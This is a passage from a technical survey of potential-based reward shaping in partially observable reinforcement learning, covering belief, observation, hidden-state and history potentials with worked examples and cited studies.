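- TopBelief measured the agent's certainty about the rocks.
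- ClosestDistance was higher when the agent was nearer to a rock whose quality it didn't know, because checks are more accurate at close range.
- NoExit gave priority to beliefs in which the agent was certain about the rocks before it exited.

All three potentials increased the original reward the planner earned at the shortest horizons, and none did significantly worse than the unshaped planner at any horizon. NoExit did much better than the unshaped planner, which tended to take the certain reward for exiting instead of looking for good rocks. This supports using belief potentials with short horizons, but NoExit was designed to prevent this mistake. A designer would need similar knowledge of another task to expect a similar gain.

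### Searching for the source of an odour

Belief potentials can also speed up planners that compute a policy in advance. In *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows*, Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2022) modelled an insect searching for the source of an odour. Turbulence breaks the odour into patches, so the insect detects it only occasionally and cannot find the source just by moving towards higher concentrations. The insect moves on a grid of 81 by 41 points, updates its belief about the source's position after each step, and earns a reward of 1 for finding it.

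They used Perseus, a planner that applies the Bellman equation to a sample of beliefs, here 45,000. The potential was minus the expected value of g(D), where D is the number of steps to the source and g increases with distance. Their choices of g included 0.1D and 0.001D². Both are zero at the source, as the rule for terminal states requires.

Heinonen and colleagues prove invariance from the Bellman equation over beliefs, but the sign of F differs between their formulas. With this potential, the sign in their main text would penalize the insect for approaching the source, while F = γΦ(b') − Φ(b) gives the encouragement they describe. Either sign preserves the optimal policy, because reversing the sign of F is the same as reversing the sign of Φ.

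With a good potential, Perseus needed far fewer iterations to find a good policy. On the large grid, planning without shaping never did as well, even in the longest runs. From one starting point 45 columns downwind, with a moderate odour source, Perseus's policy took on average 39.1 steps more than the shortest path, compared with 43.8 more for the best of the four simpler strategies in that test.

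The benefit depended on the problem and on the size of the potential. On grids of around 100 points, shaping was unnecessary and sometimes harmful. On the large grid, it could make the policy's performance fluctuate between iterations, usually more when the potential was larger. Setting g = 0.1D worked very well with γ = 0.98 but poorly with every other discount factor tested.

Part of the reason may be that the potential can be much larger in magnitude than the true values. The true value of any belief lies between 0 and 1, but a potential of −0.1D is −4.5 at a distance of 45 steps. An exact planner would cancel out the potential, but Perseus only approximates the value function, so small relative errors in large shaped values can outweigh the differences between actions.

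Heinonen and colleagues also warn against shaping terms that are not potential-based. Rewarding each odour detection would change the optimal policy, even though detections help the insect locate the source. Suppose the insect can hover where it detects the odour on 30% of steps, and each detection earns 0.1. With γ = 0.98, hovering forever is worth 0.03/0.02 = 1.5, which is more than the reward for reaching the source. A potential based on certainty can encourage detections without this problem, because its shaping rewards cannot accumulate as the insect hovers.

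### Planning with particles

When the state is continuous, a program usually cannot store the exact belief. A particle filter approximates it with a set of weighted sample states, called particles. Fischer and Taş use this representation in the Information Particle Filter Tree (IPFT), an online planner that simulates sequences of actions and observations and adds an information reward at each step. They model the problem as a ρPOMDP, a POMDP whose rewards can depend on the belief.

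The potential is λ times the negative entropy of the belief, where λ sets the weight of information. Fischer and Taş estimate the entropy from the particles by placing a smooth bump around each one, and the computation required grows with the square of the number of particles. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) notes that exact information rewards are infeasible for general continuous beliefs, so planners rely on computationally demanding sampling. However, IPFT needs few particles. It worked well with as few as 4 in one test, and it performed worse with more than 100 because it had less time to search.

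The entropy of a continuous belief has no lower limit, so this potential is unbounded as the belief narrows. This is harmless under discounting if the width of the belief shrinks by at most a constant factor per step, because the potential then grows at most linearly with the number of steps and γ^T Φ(b_T) still goes to zero.

Fischer and Taş compared two information rewards. One uses γΦ(b') − Φ(b), which satisfies the theorem, and the other uses Φ(b') − Φ(b), which omits the objective's discount factor of 0.95. The omission adds 0.05 × Φ(b') at every step. With λ = 60, a value from their sensitivity tests, the agent receives an extra 3 per step for a belief with one unit less entropy. The penalty for moving is 1 per step in the main test, so the omission changes the objective substantially.

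In that test, called Light Dark, an agent on a line earns 100 for stopping at the origin and loses 100 for stopping anywhere else. It sees its position clearly only near a light at position 10, so it may have to move away from the goal to find out where it is. The table gives the mean original reward over 1,000 runs, with one second of planning per step. The agent could move by 1 or by a larger distance of 10 or 3. Fischer and Taş developed IPFT from the planner PFT-DPW, and POMCPOW is another leading planner.

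| Planner | Discrete, step of 10 | Discrete, step of 3 | Continuous, step of 10 | Continuous, step of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPFT, discounted F | 55.4 | 27.8 | 38.4 | 32.3 |
| IPFT, undiscounted F | 58.2 | 34.8 | 35.7 | 35.9 |
| PFT-DPW | 57.4 | 33.9 | −33.1 | −19.6 |
| POMCPOW | 58.6 | −2.6 | −8.5 | −2.9 |

The information reward made a large difference in the continuous version, where both unshaped planners lost reward on average. IPFT also differs from PFT-DPW in drawing new particles for each simulation, but its performance approached PFT-DPW's as λ went to zero, which suggests that most of the gain came from the information reward. The gain was smaller in Laser Tag, where searching for a moving target already provides information. IPFT scored about −9 there, compared with −9.9 for POMCPOW and −12 for PFT-DPW.

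The theoretically correct reward was not consistently better. In the discrete version with steps of 3, it scored 6 points below PFT-DPW, while the undiscounted reward scored slightly above PFT-DPW. The theorem does not rule this out, because IPFT searches to a limited depth, which leaves a boundary term with either reward. Fischer and Taş argue that the policy IPFT converges to is also optimal for the unshaped infinite-horizon problem, but this holds only if the search depth grows as well as the number of simulations.

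### Reward machines with noisy labels

Sometimes the agent can see where it is but not how much of the task it has completed. For example, if a robot must collect coffee and then take it to an office, its position alone does not show whether it should be rewarded for reaching the office. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that tracks this progress. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the sensors that detect events such as collecting the coffee make mistakes, so the agent keeps a belief over the machine's states.

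They use the expected state potential, with each machine state's potential equal to the number of machine states minus the number of transitions needed to complete the task. The coffee machine has four states:

| Machine state | Potential |
|---|---|
| No coffee | 3 |
| Has coffee | 3 |
| Task complete | 4 |
| Task failed | Minus a large number |

In the paper's worked example, the agent's initial belief puts all the probability on having no coffee. After one step, the belief splits the probability equally between having coffee and having completed the task. The expected potential rises from 3 to 3.5, so with γ = 0.9 the shaping reward is 0.9 × 3.5 − 3 = 0.15.

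This potential does not encourage the agent to collect the coffee. The first two states have the same potential because the machine lets the agent complete the task in one transition if the coffee and the office are in the same place. Collecting the coffee therefore earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3, the same as not collecting it. The failed state can also dominate the expected potential. If the failed state's potential were −1,000, a 1% belief in failure would lower the expected potential by about 10.

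How an episode ends can break the guarantee. The paper's algorithm stops an episode once the agent gives at least a 50% probability to the task being complete or failed, and it gives the completed state a potential of 4 instead of zero. Suppose the agent can end the episode now with the belief in the example, for a task reward of 0.5, or wait three steps and then complete the task with certainty, for a discounted reward of 0.73. Without shaping, waiting is better. If shaping is added and the final potential stays in the return, ending now is worth 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65, while waiting is worth 0.73 + 0.9⁴ × 4 − 3, or about 0.35. Using the usual final potential of zero makes waiting better again.

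Parac and colleagues' agent also learns the machine from noisy experience. On the coffee task, it took longer to learn than an agent with a perfect handcrafted machine but eventually matched it. They leave shaping on by default because a test without it supported that choice.

### Inaccurate and revised beliefs

Potentials cancel even when the belief is incorrect. If a faulty filter produces an estimate b̂ from the agent's history, the potentials of successive estimates still telescope, whatever the true state is, so shaping preserves the ranking of policies in the real environment. The Bellman proof may fail because b̂ may not contain enough information to predict the next observation, but telescoping does not require that information.

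An inaccurate filter can still harm the agent in other ways. A planner with the wrong model finds the best policy for that model, with or without shaping. Heinonen and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong model by placing their insect in air more turbulent than its model assumed. The average delay rose from 39.1 to 349.1 steps, and the share of trials in which the insect failed to find the source within 10,000 steps rose from 0.005% to 2.6%. They did not run an unshaped policy, so the result shows the harm from a wrong model but not an effect of shaping.

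Errors also matter if the task reward itself depends on the belief. Parac and colleagues reward the agent when its belief that the task is complete increases. The agent can then earn reward for false confidence caused by a faulty sensor, and shaping would preserve that incentive along with the rest of the objective.

The guarantee fails if the program revises a belief after adding its potential but before subtracting it. If A_t is the number added for the belief at step t and B_t is the number subtracted, the total shaping reward becomes

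−Φ(b0) + γ(A_1 − B_1) + γ²(A_2 − B_2) + …

The agent's actions can influence these differences. Suppose a robot can finish its task for a reward of 5 or look around with a sensor that gives a false alarm on every look. Each alarm raises the potential from 0 to 1, and the program corrects the belief, returning the potential to 0, before it calculates the next shaping reward. With γ = 0.9, every look earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so looking forever is worth 9 and the robot never finishes. If the program instead subtracted the potential of 1 that it had used in the previous step, the first look would earn 0.9 and each later look would earn −0.1, for a discounted total of 0.

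The simplest remedy is to store each potential when the program adds it and subtract the stored number at the next step. IPFT achieves the same result within a simulation by passing the same particles from one step to the next, since drawing new particles in between would make the two entropy estimates differ. It draws new particles for the starting belief of each simulation, but it does so before choosing an action, so the starting potential does not favour any action.

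The same problem can arise when a neural network encodes the agent's history and its weights change during training. The designer can calculate potentials with a copy of the network that stays fixed during each episode. If the agent learns from stored experience, the program can instead recalculate both potentials in each transition with the same version of the network. Parac and colleagues' method changes its reward machine only between batches of episodes, so each episode uses a single potential, and it restarts the policy from scratch after each change.

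## Potentials over observations and hidden states

Keeping a belief up to date requires a model of the environment and can take a lot of computation, so a designer may prefer a potential that is easier to calculate. During training, the potential could be computed from a robot's latest camera image or from the true state stored in a simulator. The 1999 theorem does not directly guarantee that either choice preserves the optimal behaviour, because an image may not contain enough information to predict what happens next, and the agent never sees the simulator's state.

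Shaping with any bounded potential lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, so it does not change which policies are optimal. But a learner that bootstraps can come to prefer the wrong action if its value estimates leave out something the potential depends on.

### Telescoping without a Markov state

Let φ_t be any number that the program calculates at step t. It may depend on the current observation, the hidden state or everything that has happened so far. With the shaping reward F_t = γφ_(t+1) − φ_t, these numbers telescope in the same way as state potentials. The cancellation relies only on the program subtracting each number that it has added, so φ_t doesn't have to help predict the future. If γ is below 1 and the numbers stay within fixed bounds, then

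J'(π) = J(π) − E[φ_0]

for every policy π, whether or not it uses memory. If a robot can react only to its latest observation, shaping preserves the ranking of all the policies it can follow. The best memoryless policy therefore remains the best memoryless policy.

The program has to set φ_0 before the agent acts. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) uses a definition in which the agent acts before it receives its first observation. If shaping began with that observation, the agent could influence φ_0. For example, if one action produced an observation with a potential of 5 and another produced one with a potential of 0, shaping would subtract 5 from the return of the first action and nothing from the second. Starting one step earlier, with a constant potential for the empty history, fixes this.

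A potential over hidden states can also change how a risk-sensitive agent ranks policies under CVaR. Even if every episode begins with the same observation, the hidden starting state can vary, so the potential can subtract different amounts from the returns of different episodes. The same can happen when the starting state is random and observed.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, prove a general result for episodes. If an episode lasts N steps, shaping changes the expected return from step t onwards by

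E[γ^(N−t) φ_N − φ_t]

The optimal policies stay the same if this quantity does not depend on the action at step t. Setting φ_N to zero is enough if the program sets φ_t before the agent acts. Under these conditions, φ may depend on anything, including the agent's whole training history.

Under Bahrpeyma's stricter condition, a claim of invariance applies only to a process whose state or history includes everything the potential depends on. This condition is necessary for the Bellman equation but not for full returns.

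### One value for two hidden states

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, with γ = 1. Action L gives a reward of 1 and leads to hidden state x, while R gives no reward and leads to hidden state y. The two states look the same to the agent, and the episode ends one step later with no further reward. The designer sets Φ(y) = 5 and every other potential to 0.

A learner that uses full returns still prefers L. A one-step learner adds the first reward to its estimated value of the next observation. Since x and y produce the same observation, it has a single value v for both.

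| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1 | 0 |
| Shaping reward, first step | 0 | 5 |
| Shaping reward, second step | 0 | −5 |
| Full shaped return | 1 | 0 |
| One-step estimate | 1 + v | 5 + v |

The one-step learner favours R by 4, whatever v is. If a fraction p of its visits are to y, v settles at −5p. An agent that always chooses R therefore has v = −5 and values R at 0, which is the return it receives. It wrongly values L at −4 because it applies v = −5 to x as well.

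Without shaping, this learner would choose correctly, because x and y are both worth 0 and one shared value describes them both. With shaping, the difference between x and y matters, because the learner credits an action with the next state's potential minus the average potential of all the states that share its observation. In the example, this adds 5 − 5p to R and −5p to L. The error changes the agent's choice only if the potentials differ by more than the true advantage, so Φ(y) = 0.5 would not have changed it.

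According to *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024), a one-step learner that treats observations as states finds the values of an "effective MDP", whose rewards and transitions average over the hidden states behind each observation. A learner that uses full returns averages the true returns instead.

They illustrate the effective MDP with a T-shaped maze, where the colour of the first square shows which way to turn at the end of a corridor. Going up at the junction always reaches the goal after one colour and never after the other, but the effective MDP predicts that going up reaches it half the time.

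Many algorithms mix the two kinds of estimate, using a parameter λ that is 0 for one-step bootstrapping and 1 for full returns. In the example with L and R, the estimate for R exceeds the estimate for L by 4 − 5λ. The learner therefore wrongly chooses R if λ is below 0.8 and correctly chooses L if λ is above 0.8.

Allen and colleagues call the difference between estimates made with two values of λ the λ-discrepancy, and use it to detect missing information. They prove it is zero in every MDP and almost always non-zero in a broad class of POMDPs. In the example it is zero without shaping, since both kinds of learner value L at 1 and R at 0. With shaping, if the agent takes each action half the time, v is −2.5 and the one-step estimates are −1.5 for L and 2.5 for R, each 2.5 away from the full-return estimate.

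Allen and colleagues' measure could be used to test a potential, though they did not study shaping. If the value estimates take account of everything the potential depends on, shaping lowers the estimates for every λ by the same amount, so the discrepancy for a fixed policy stays the same. A change in the discrepancy after the designer adds F would suggest that the estimates leave out something the potential depends on.

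### Two observations with the same belief

Now suppose L and R lead to the same hidden state, but a lamp shines red after L and green after R. The task rewards are unchanged, and the designer sets Φ(green) = 5 and Φ(red) = 0. The colour gives no information about the hidden state, so the agent has the same belief in both cases.

A planner that stores one value for each belief now makes the earlier mistake. It values L at 1 + v and R at 5 + v, and chooses R. A belief contains everything about the past that matters for the original rewards, but the shaped reward on the last step also depends on the colour of the lamp.

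A learner that stores a value for each observation chooses correctly here, because it has separate values for red and green. So does a planner that follows every sequence of actions and observations to the end of the episode without merging equal beliefs. The belief planner can also choose correctly if it stores a value for each pair of belief and latest observation, or if the designer replaces Φ(o) with a potential over beliefs.

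Let z be whatever the learner uses to look up a value, such as an observation, a belief or a history. If the potential Φ is a function of z and the shaped learner's estimates are lower than an unshaped learner's by Φ(z), the potentials cancel in the temporal-difference error, as they do for a learner that observes the state. They cancel even if z is not enough to predict the future, so Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial values also holds under partial observability. A learner that uses only observations may still find a poor policy, but a potential over observations does not change which policies it can converge to.

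When value estimates are bootstrapped, the potential should therefore be a function of the same input as those estimates. A potential over observations meets this condition for a learner with one value per observation, but not for a planner with one value per belief.

### Terminal observations

The potential must also be zero at the end of an episode. This is a problem for a potential over observations if the final observation can occur earlier, because Φ(o) has the same value both times.

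Suppose a delivery robot passes a doorway halfway along its route, and the designer sets Φ(doorway) = 3 to encourage it to get that far. Later the robot chooses between two exits. The correct exit gives a reward of 1 and leaves the robot facing a wall, which has potential 0. The wrong exit gives no reward and leaves the robot facing a doorway. With γ = 1, if the program keeps the final potential, the correct exit is worth 1 and the wrong exit 3, apart from a term they share.

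Setting Φ(doorway) to 0 throughout the episode would restore the guarantee, but it would also remove the encouragement halfway along the route. A better solution is to use a termination flag, so that the program sets Φ(doorway) to 0 if the episode has just ended and to 3 otherwise. The learner already needs this flag to avoid adding an estimated future value after the last step. The policy and the value estimates do not need the flag as an extra input.

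Müller and Kudenko derive the zero rule from the equivalence with initial values. A terminal state has no future rewards, so its value must be zero, and a learner takes no action there that could correct a nonzero starting value.

Potentials from a trained model also need the terminal flag. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) builds potentials with help from a vision-language model. It states that the only requirement for invariance in finite episodes is zero potential in all terminal states. A model that scores a single image cannot always detect whether the episode has ended. Bahrpeyma notes that training does not guarantee a zero potential at the end, so the designer has to impose it.

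The zero rule is enough when learning from full returns, but a bootstrapping learner also needs value estimates that use the information the potential depends on. If the model scored an overhead view of a room while the agent saw only what was in front of it, the potential would depend on information hidden from the agent.

### Potentials from a simulator's state

A simulator stores the position of every object, so a designer can base a potential on the robot's distance from an object it has not yet found. The robot's policy still has to work from observations, because the hidden state will not be available after training.

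With full returns, such a potential is safe. It can also work with bootstrapping if the value estimates depend on the agent's whole history, even though a history does not determine the hidden state. The estimates for a history h then settle at

V'(h) = V(h) − E[Φ(s) | h]

When the agent acts and reaches a longer history h', the shaping reward adds γΦ(s') and the estimate for h' subtracts γ times the average of Φ(s') given h'. These terms cancel on average because h' contains h and the latest action and observation. In the example with L and R, the observation left out the action that determined the potential.

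An accurate belief works as well as the full history because it gives the same average potential. The hidden-state potential then has the same average effect as the expected state potential under the belief, so it doesn't reward the agent for gathering information either.

The disadvantage of a potential over hidden states is that it adds noise to the return. Suppose a history leaves the potential equally likely to be 0 or 10. Even if the original return from that point is certain, the shaped return will be 5 above or below its average. Using the average potential of 5 would remove this noise, but calculating that average requires the belief.

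Another option is to let the value estimates depend on the hidden state during training. Actor-critic methods allow this because they train a policy (the actor) and a separate model that estimates values (the critic). The critic is needed only for training, so it can use information that the actor will never have.

Baisero and Amato show that a critic should not use the hidden state alone. In one of their tasks, an agent must look at the colour of a beacon to learn which of two exits is good. The agent's chance of success depends on whether it has already seen the beacon, but its position does not show this. A critic given only the state therefore averages over agents that have seen the beacon and agents that have not.

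They prove that the value of a state is generally not well defined when the policy has memory. Calculating it would require the probability of each history given the state, but histories of different lengths have no common distribution, so the critic's target can keep shifting during training, even with full returns. For a policy that depends only on the latest observation, the value can be well defined but is still generally biased.

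They remove the bias with a critic V(h, s) that depends on both the history and the state. In their tests, this critic led to better policies or faster learning than critics that used only one of the two.

*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) shows that the critic can use any signal that depends on the state, instead of the full state, and still give unbiased policy gradient estimates. The potential Φ(s) is such a signal, so a designer could give the critic just the history and Φ(s), which is enough for the potentials to cancel on every step.

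The table shows how shaping affects one-step bootstrapping for different combinations of potential and value estimate. "Exact" means that the potentials cancel in every update, and "on average" means that they cancel in expectation but add noise. Neither implies that the unshaped learner would find a good policy.

| Value estimates depend on | Observation potential | Hidden-state potential | History potential |
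|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Exact | Can fail | Can fail |
| Belief | Can fail | On average | Can fail |
| Hidden state | Can fail | Exact | Can fail |
| History | Exact | On average | Exact |
| History and hidden state | Exact | Exact | Exact |

A simulator-state potential can also reveal hidden information to the policy. Some agents receive their previous reward as an input, and if that reward includes F, they can use it to infer the hidden state.

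Suppose a simulator hides a prize behind the left or right door on the first step, with equal probability. Opening the correct door gives a reward of 1. The agent can also look first, which gives a reward of −0.1 and reveals where the prize is, so the best policy is to look first, for a total reward of 0.9. Now let the potential be 1 while the prize is on the left and 0 otherwise, with γ = 1. The agent receives a shaping reward of 1 if the prize is hidden on the left and 0 if it is hidden on the right, so it can open the correct door without looking and earn 1.

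When the shaping rewards stop after training, the agent always reads 0, opens the door on the right and finds the prize only half the time. The potentials cancelled in every training episode, but the shaping rewards let the agent use a policy that it could not follow without them.

The remedy is to train the policy on the shaped rewards but give it only the original ones as input. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) likewise includes only the original rewards in the agent's history in its theory.

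### Potentials over histories

Some useful potentials depend on what the agent has already done. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the potential over the states visited so far, so it can reflect which subgoals the agent has reached. The paper's invariance proof is sound for full returns. However, if the current state does not show which subgoals the agent has reached, a learner with one value per state can make the same mistake as in the L and R example.

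Histories also matter for intrinsic motivation, which rewards an agent for exploring. A typical bonus depends on how new a state is to the agent and can change the optimal policy. In the "noisy TV" problem, for example, an agent that seeks unpredictable images stays in front of a screen that keeps changing.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) converts such bonuses into potential-based rewards. The simplest version gives each bonus as usual and subtracts them all on the last step, adjusted for discounting. If γ = 0.9 and the agent receives bonuses of 1 on the first two steps of a three-step episode, the deduction on the last step is 1/0.81 + 1/0.9, or about 2.35. Discounted to the start of the episode, the deduction and the bonuses both equal 1.9. The proof assumes that no bonus depends on later actions.

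The size of the deduction depends on the agent's history. Suppose two routes lead to the same final state, but only one earns a bonus of 5 on the way. A one-step learner with a single value for that state averages the deductions, so it favours the route with the bonus even if the other route has a slightly higher task reward.

Forbes and colleagues regard the late deduction as an advantage because it makes it harder for the agent to discover that the deduction cancels the bonuses. They expect the agent to learn this eventually, but a one-step learner may never do so if its value estimates leave out the bonuses it has already received.

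They also describe a more general method that can take back each bonus after a fixed delay of D steps. The value estimates then have to reflect the last D bonuses, so a shorter delay requires less memory. With no delay, the deductions cancel the bonuses immediately and the agent receives no guidance.

In two small environments, these methods kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and sometimes sped up training. In 2025, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* tested them in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very rare rewards, but neither method outperformed an agent that received the uncorrected bonus. Gradually removing the bonus didn't outperform that agent either.

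The size of the corrections may be part of the reason. With γ = 0.99, taking back a bonus of 1 from the first step of a 1,000-step episode requires a deduction of about 23,000 on the last step. The 2025 paper proposes a method that changes the bonus only when the critics' estimates indicate that the bonus would alter which actions are best. This method did outperform the uncorrected bonus, but its corrections depend on the critics' estimates, which partial observability can bias.

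Lidayan and colleagues include the agent's whole training history in its state. A learning algorithm then becomes a policy in a larger decision process, a Bayes-adaptive MDP. The agent begins with a probability distribution over the environments it might be in, and the best policy is the algorithm that learns best on average. They prove that an added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best algorithm if and only if it is a potential-based reward over histories. Their formulation extends to POMDPs, where the history contains observations instead of states.

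Lidayan and colleagues tested this by training a recurrent neural network to play a game with two levers. One lever paid out 10% of the time and the other 90%, and the network had 10 pulls to find and use the better one. The potential was the number of times the network had pulled whichever lever paid out first, a count that a recurrent network can keep in its memory. Shaping helped the network learn sooner to stay with a winning lever, and the network still reached the best strategy. When they used the count directly as a reward, the network stayed with the first winning lever too often, even when it was the worse one.

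Shared values can sometimes help exploration. In another of their experiments, an agent in a single state chose among 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10. The potential was the number n of different levers tried so far, and γ was 0.9. Trying a new lever gives a shaping reward of 0.9(n + 1) − n = 0.9 − 0.1n, while repeating an old one gives −0.1n. Trying a new lever gives 0.9 more immediately but lowers every later shaping reward by 0.1, and these later reductions have a discounted total of −0.9.

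A learner that kept track of n could cancel these two effects. This agent had only one state, so it credited the 0.9 to the new lever and spread the later losses over all the levers, which created a temporary bonus for exploration. Once the agent had tried every lever, each pull gave a shaping reward of −10, which no longer affected its choice. The agent learned to pull the correct lever every time. With a bonus for varied choices instead, it kept switching between the correct lever and others.

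The count works because it never decreases and has an upper limit. Lidayan and colleagues prove that with any potential that has these two properties, the policy that maximizes the shaped return eventually comes within any chosen distance of the true optimum. They let the potential carry over from one episode to the next, and they criticize the final deduction in Forbes and colleagues' method because information does not lose its value when an episode ends. Carrying the potential over makes the guarantee approximate and limits it to late in training.

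Carrying the potential over leaves the boundary term γ^T φ_T in each episode. If all episodes have the same length, the term's influence on the choice of policy fades as the potential stops rising. But if the agent can end an episode early, even a constant potential can affect that choice. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 1, the term is 0.90 after 10 steps and 0.13 after 200, so the agent gains by ending the episode sooner, even by failing.

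This did not cause a conflict in their test on Mountain Car, in which a car has to build up speed by first climbing the slope opposite its goal. Each step gave a reward of −1, and episodes ended when the car reached the goal or after 200 steps, so the task already favoured finishing early. Rewarding the car directly for its distance from the bottom of the valley led it to avoid the goal and collect more of these rewards. Using the current distance as a state potential preserved the optimal policy but did not speed up learning. A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far in training worked best and helped the car learn to reach the goal sooner.
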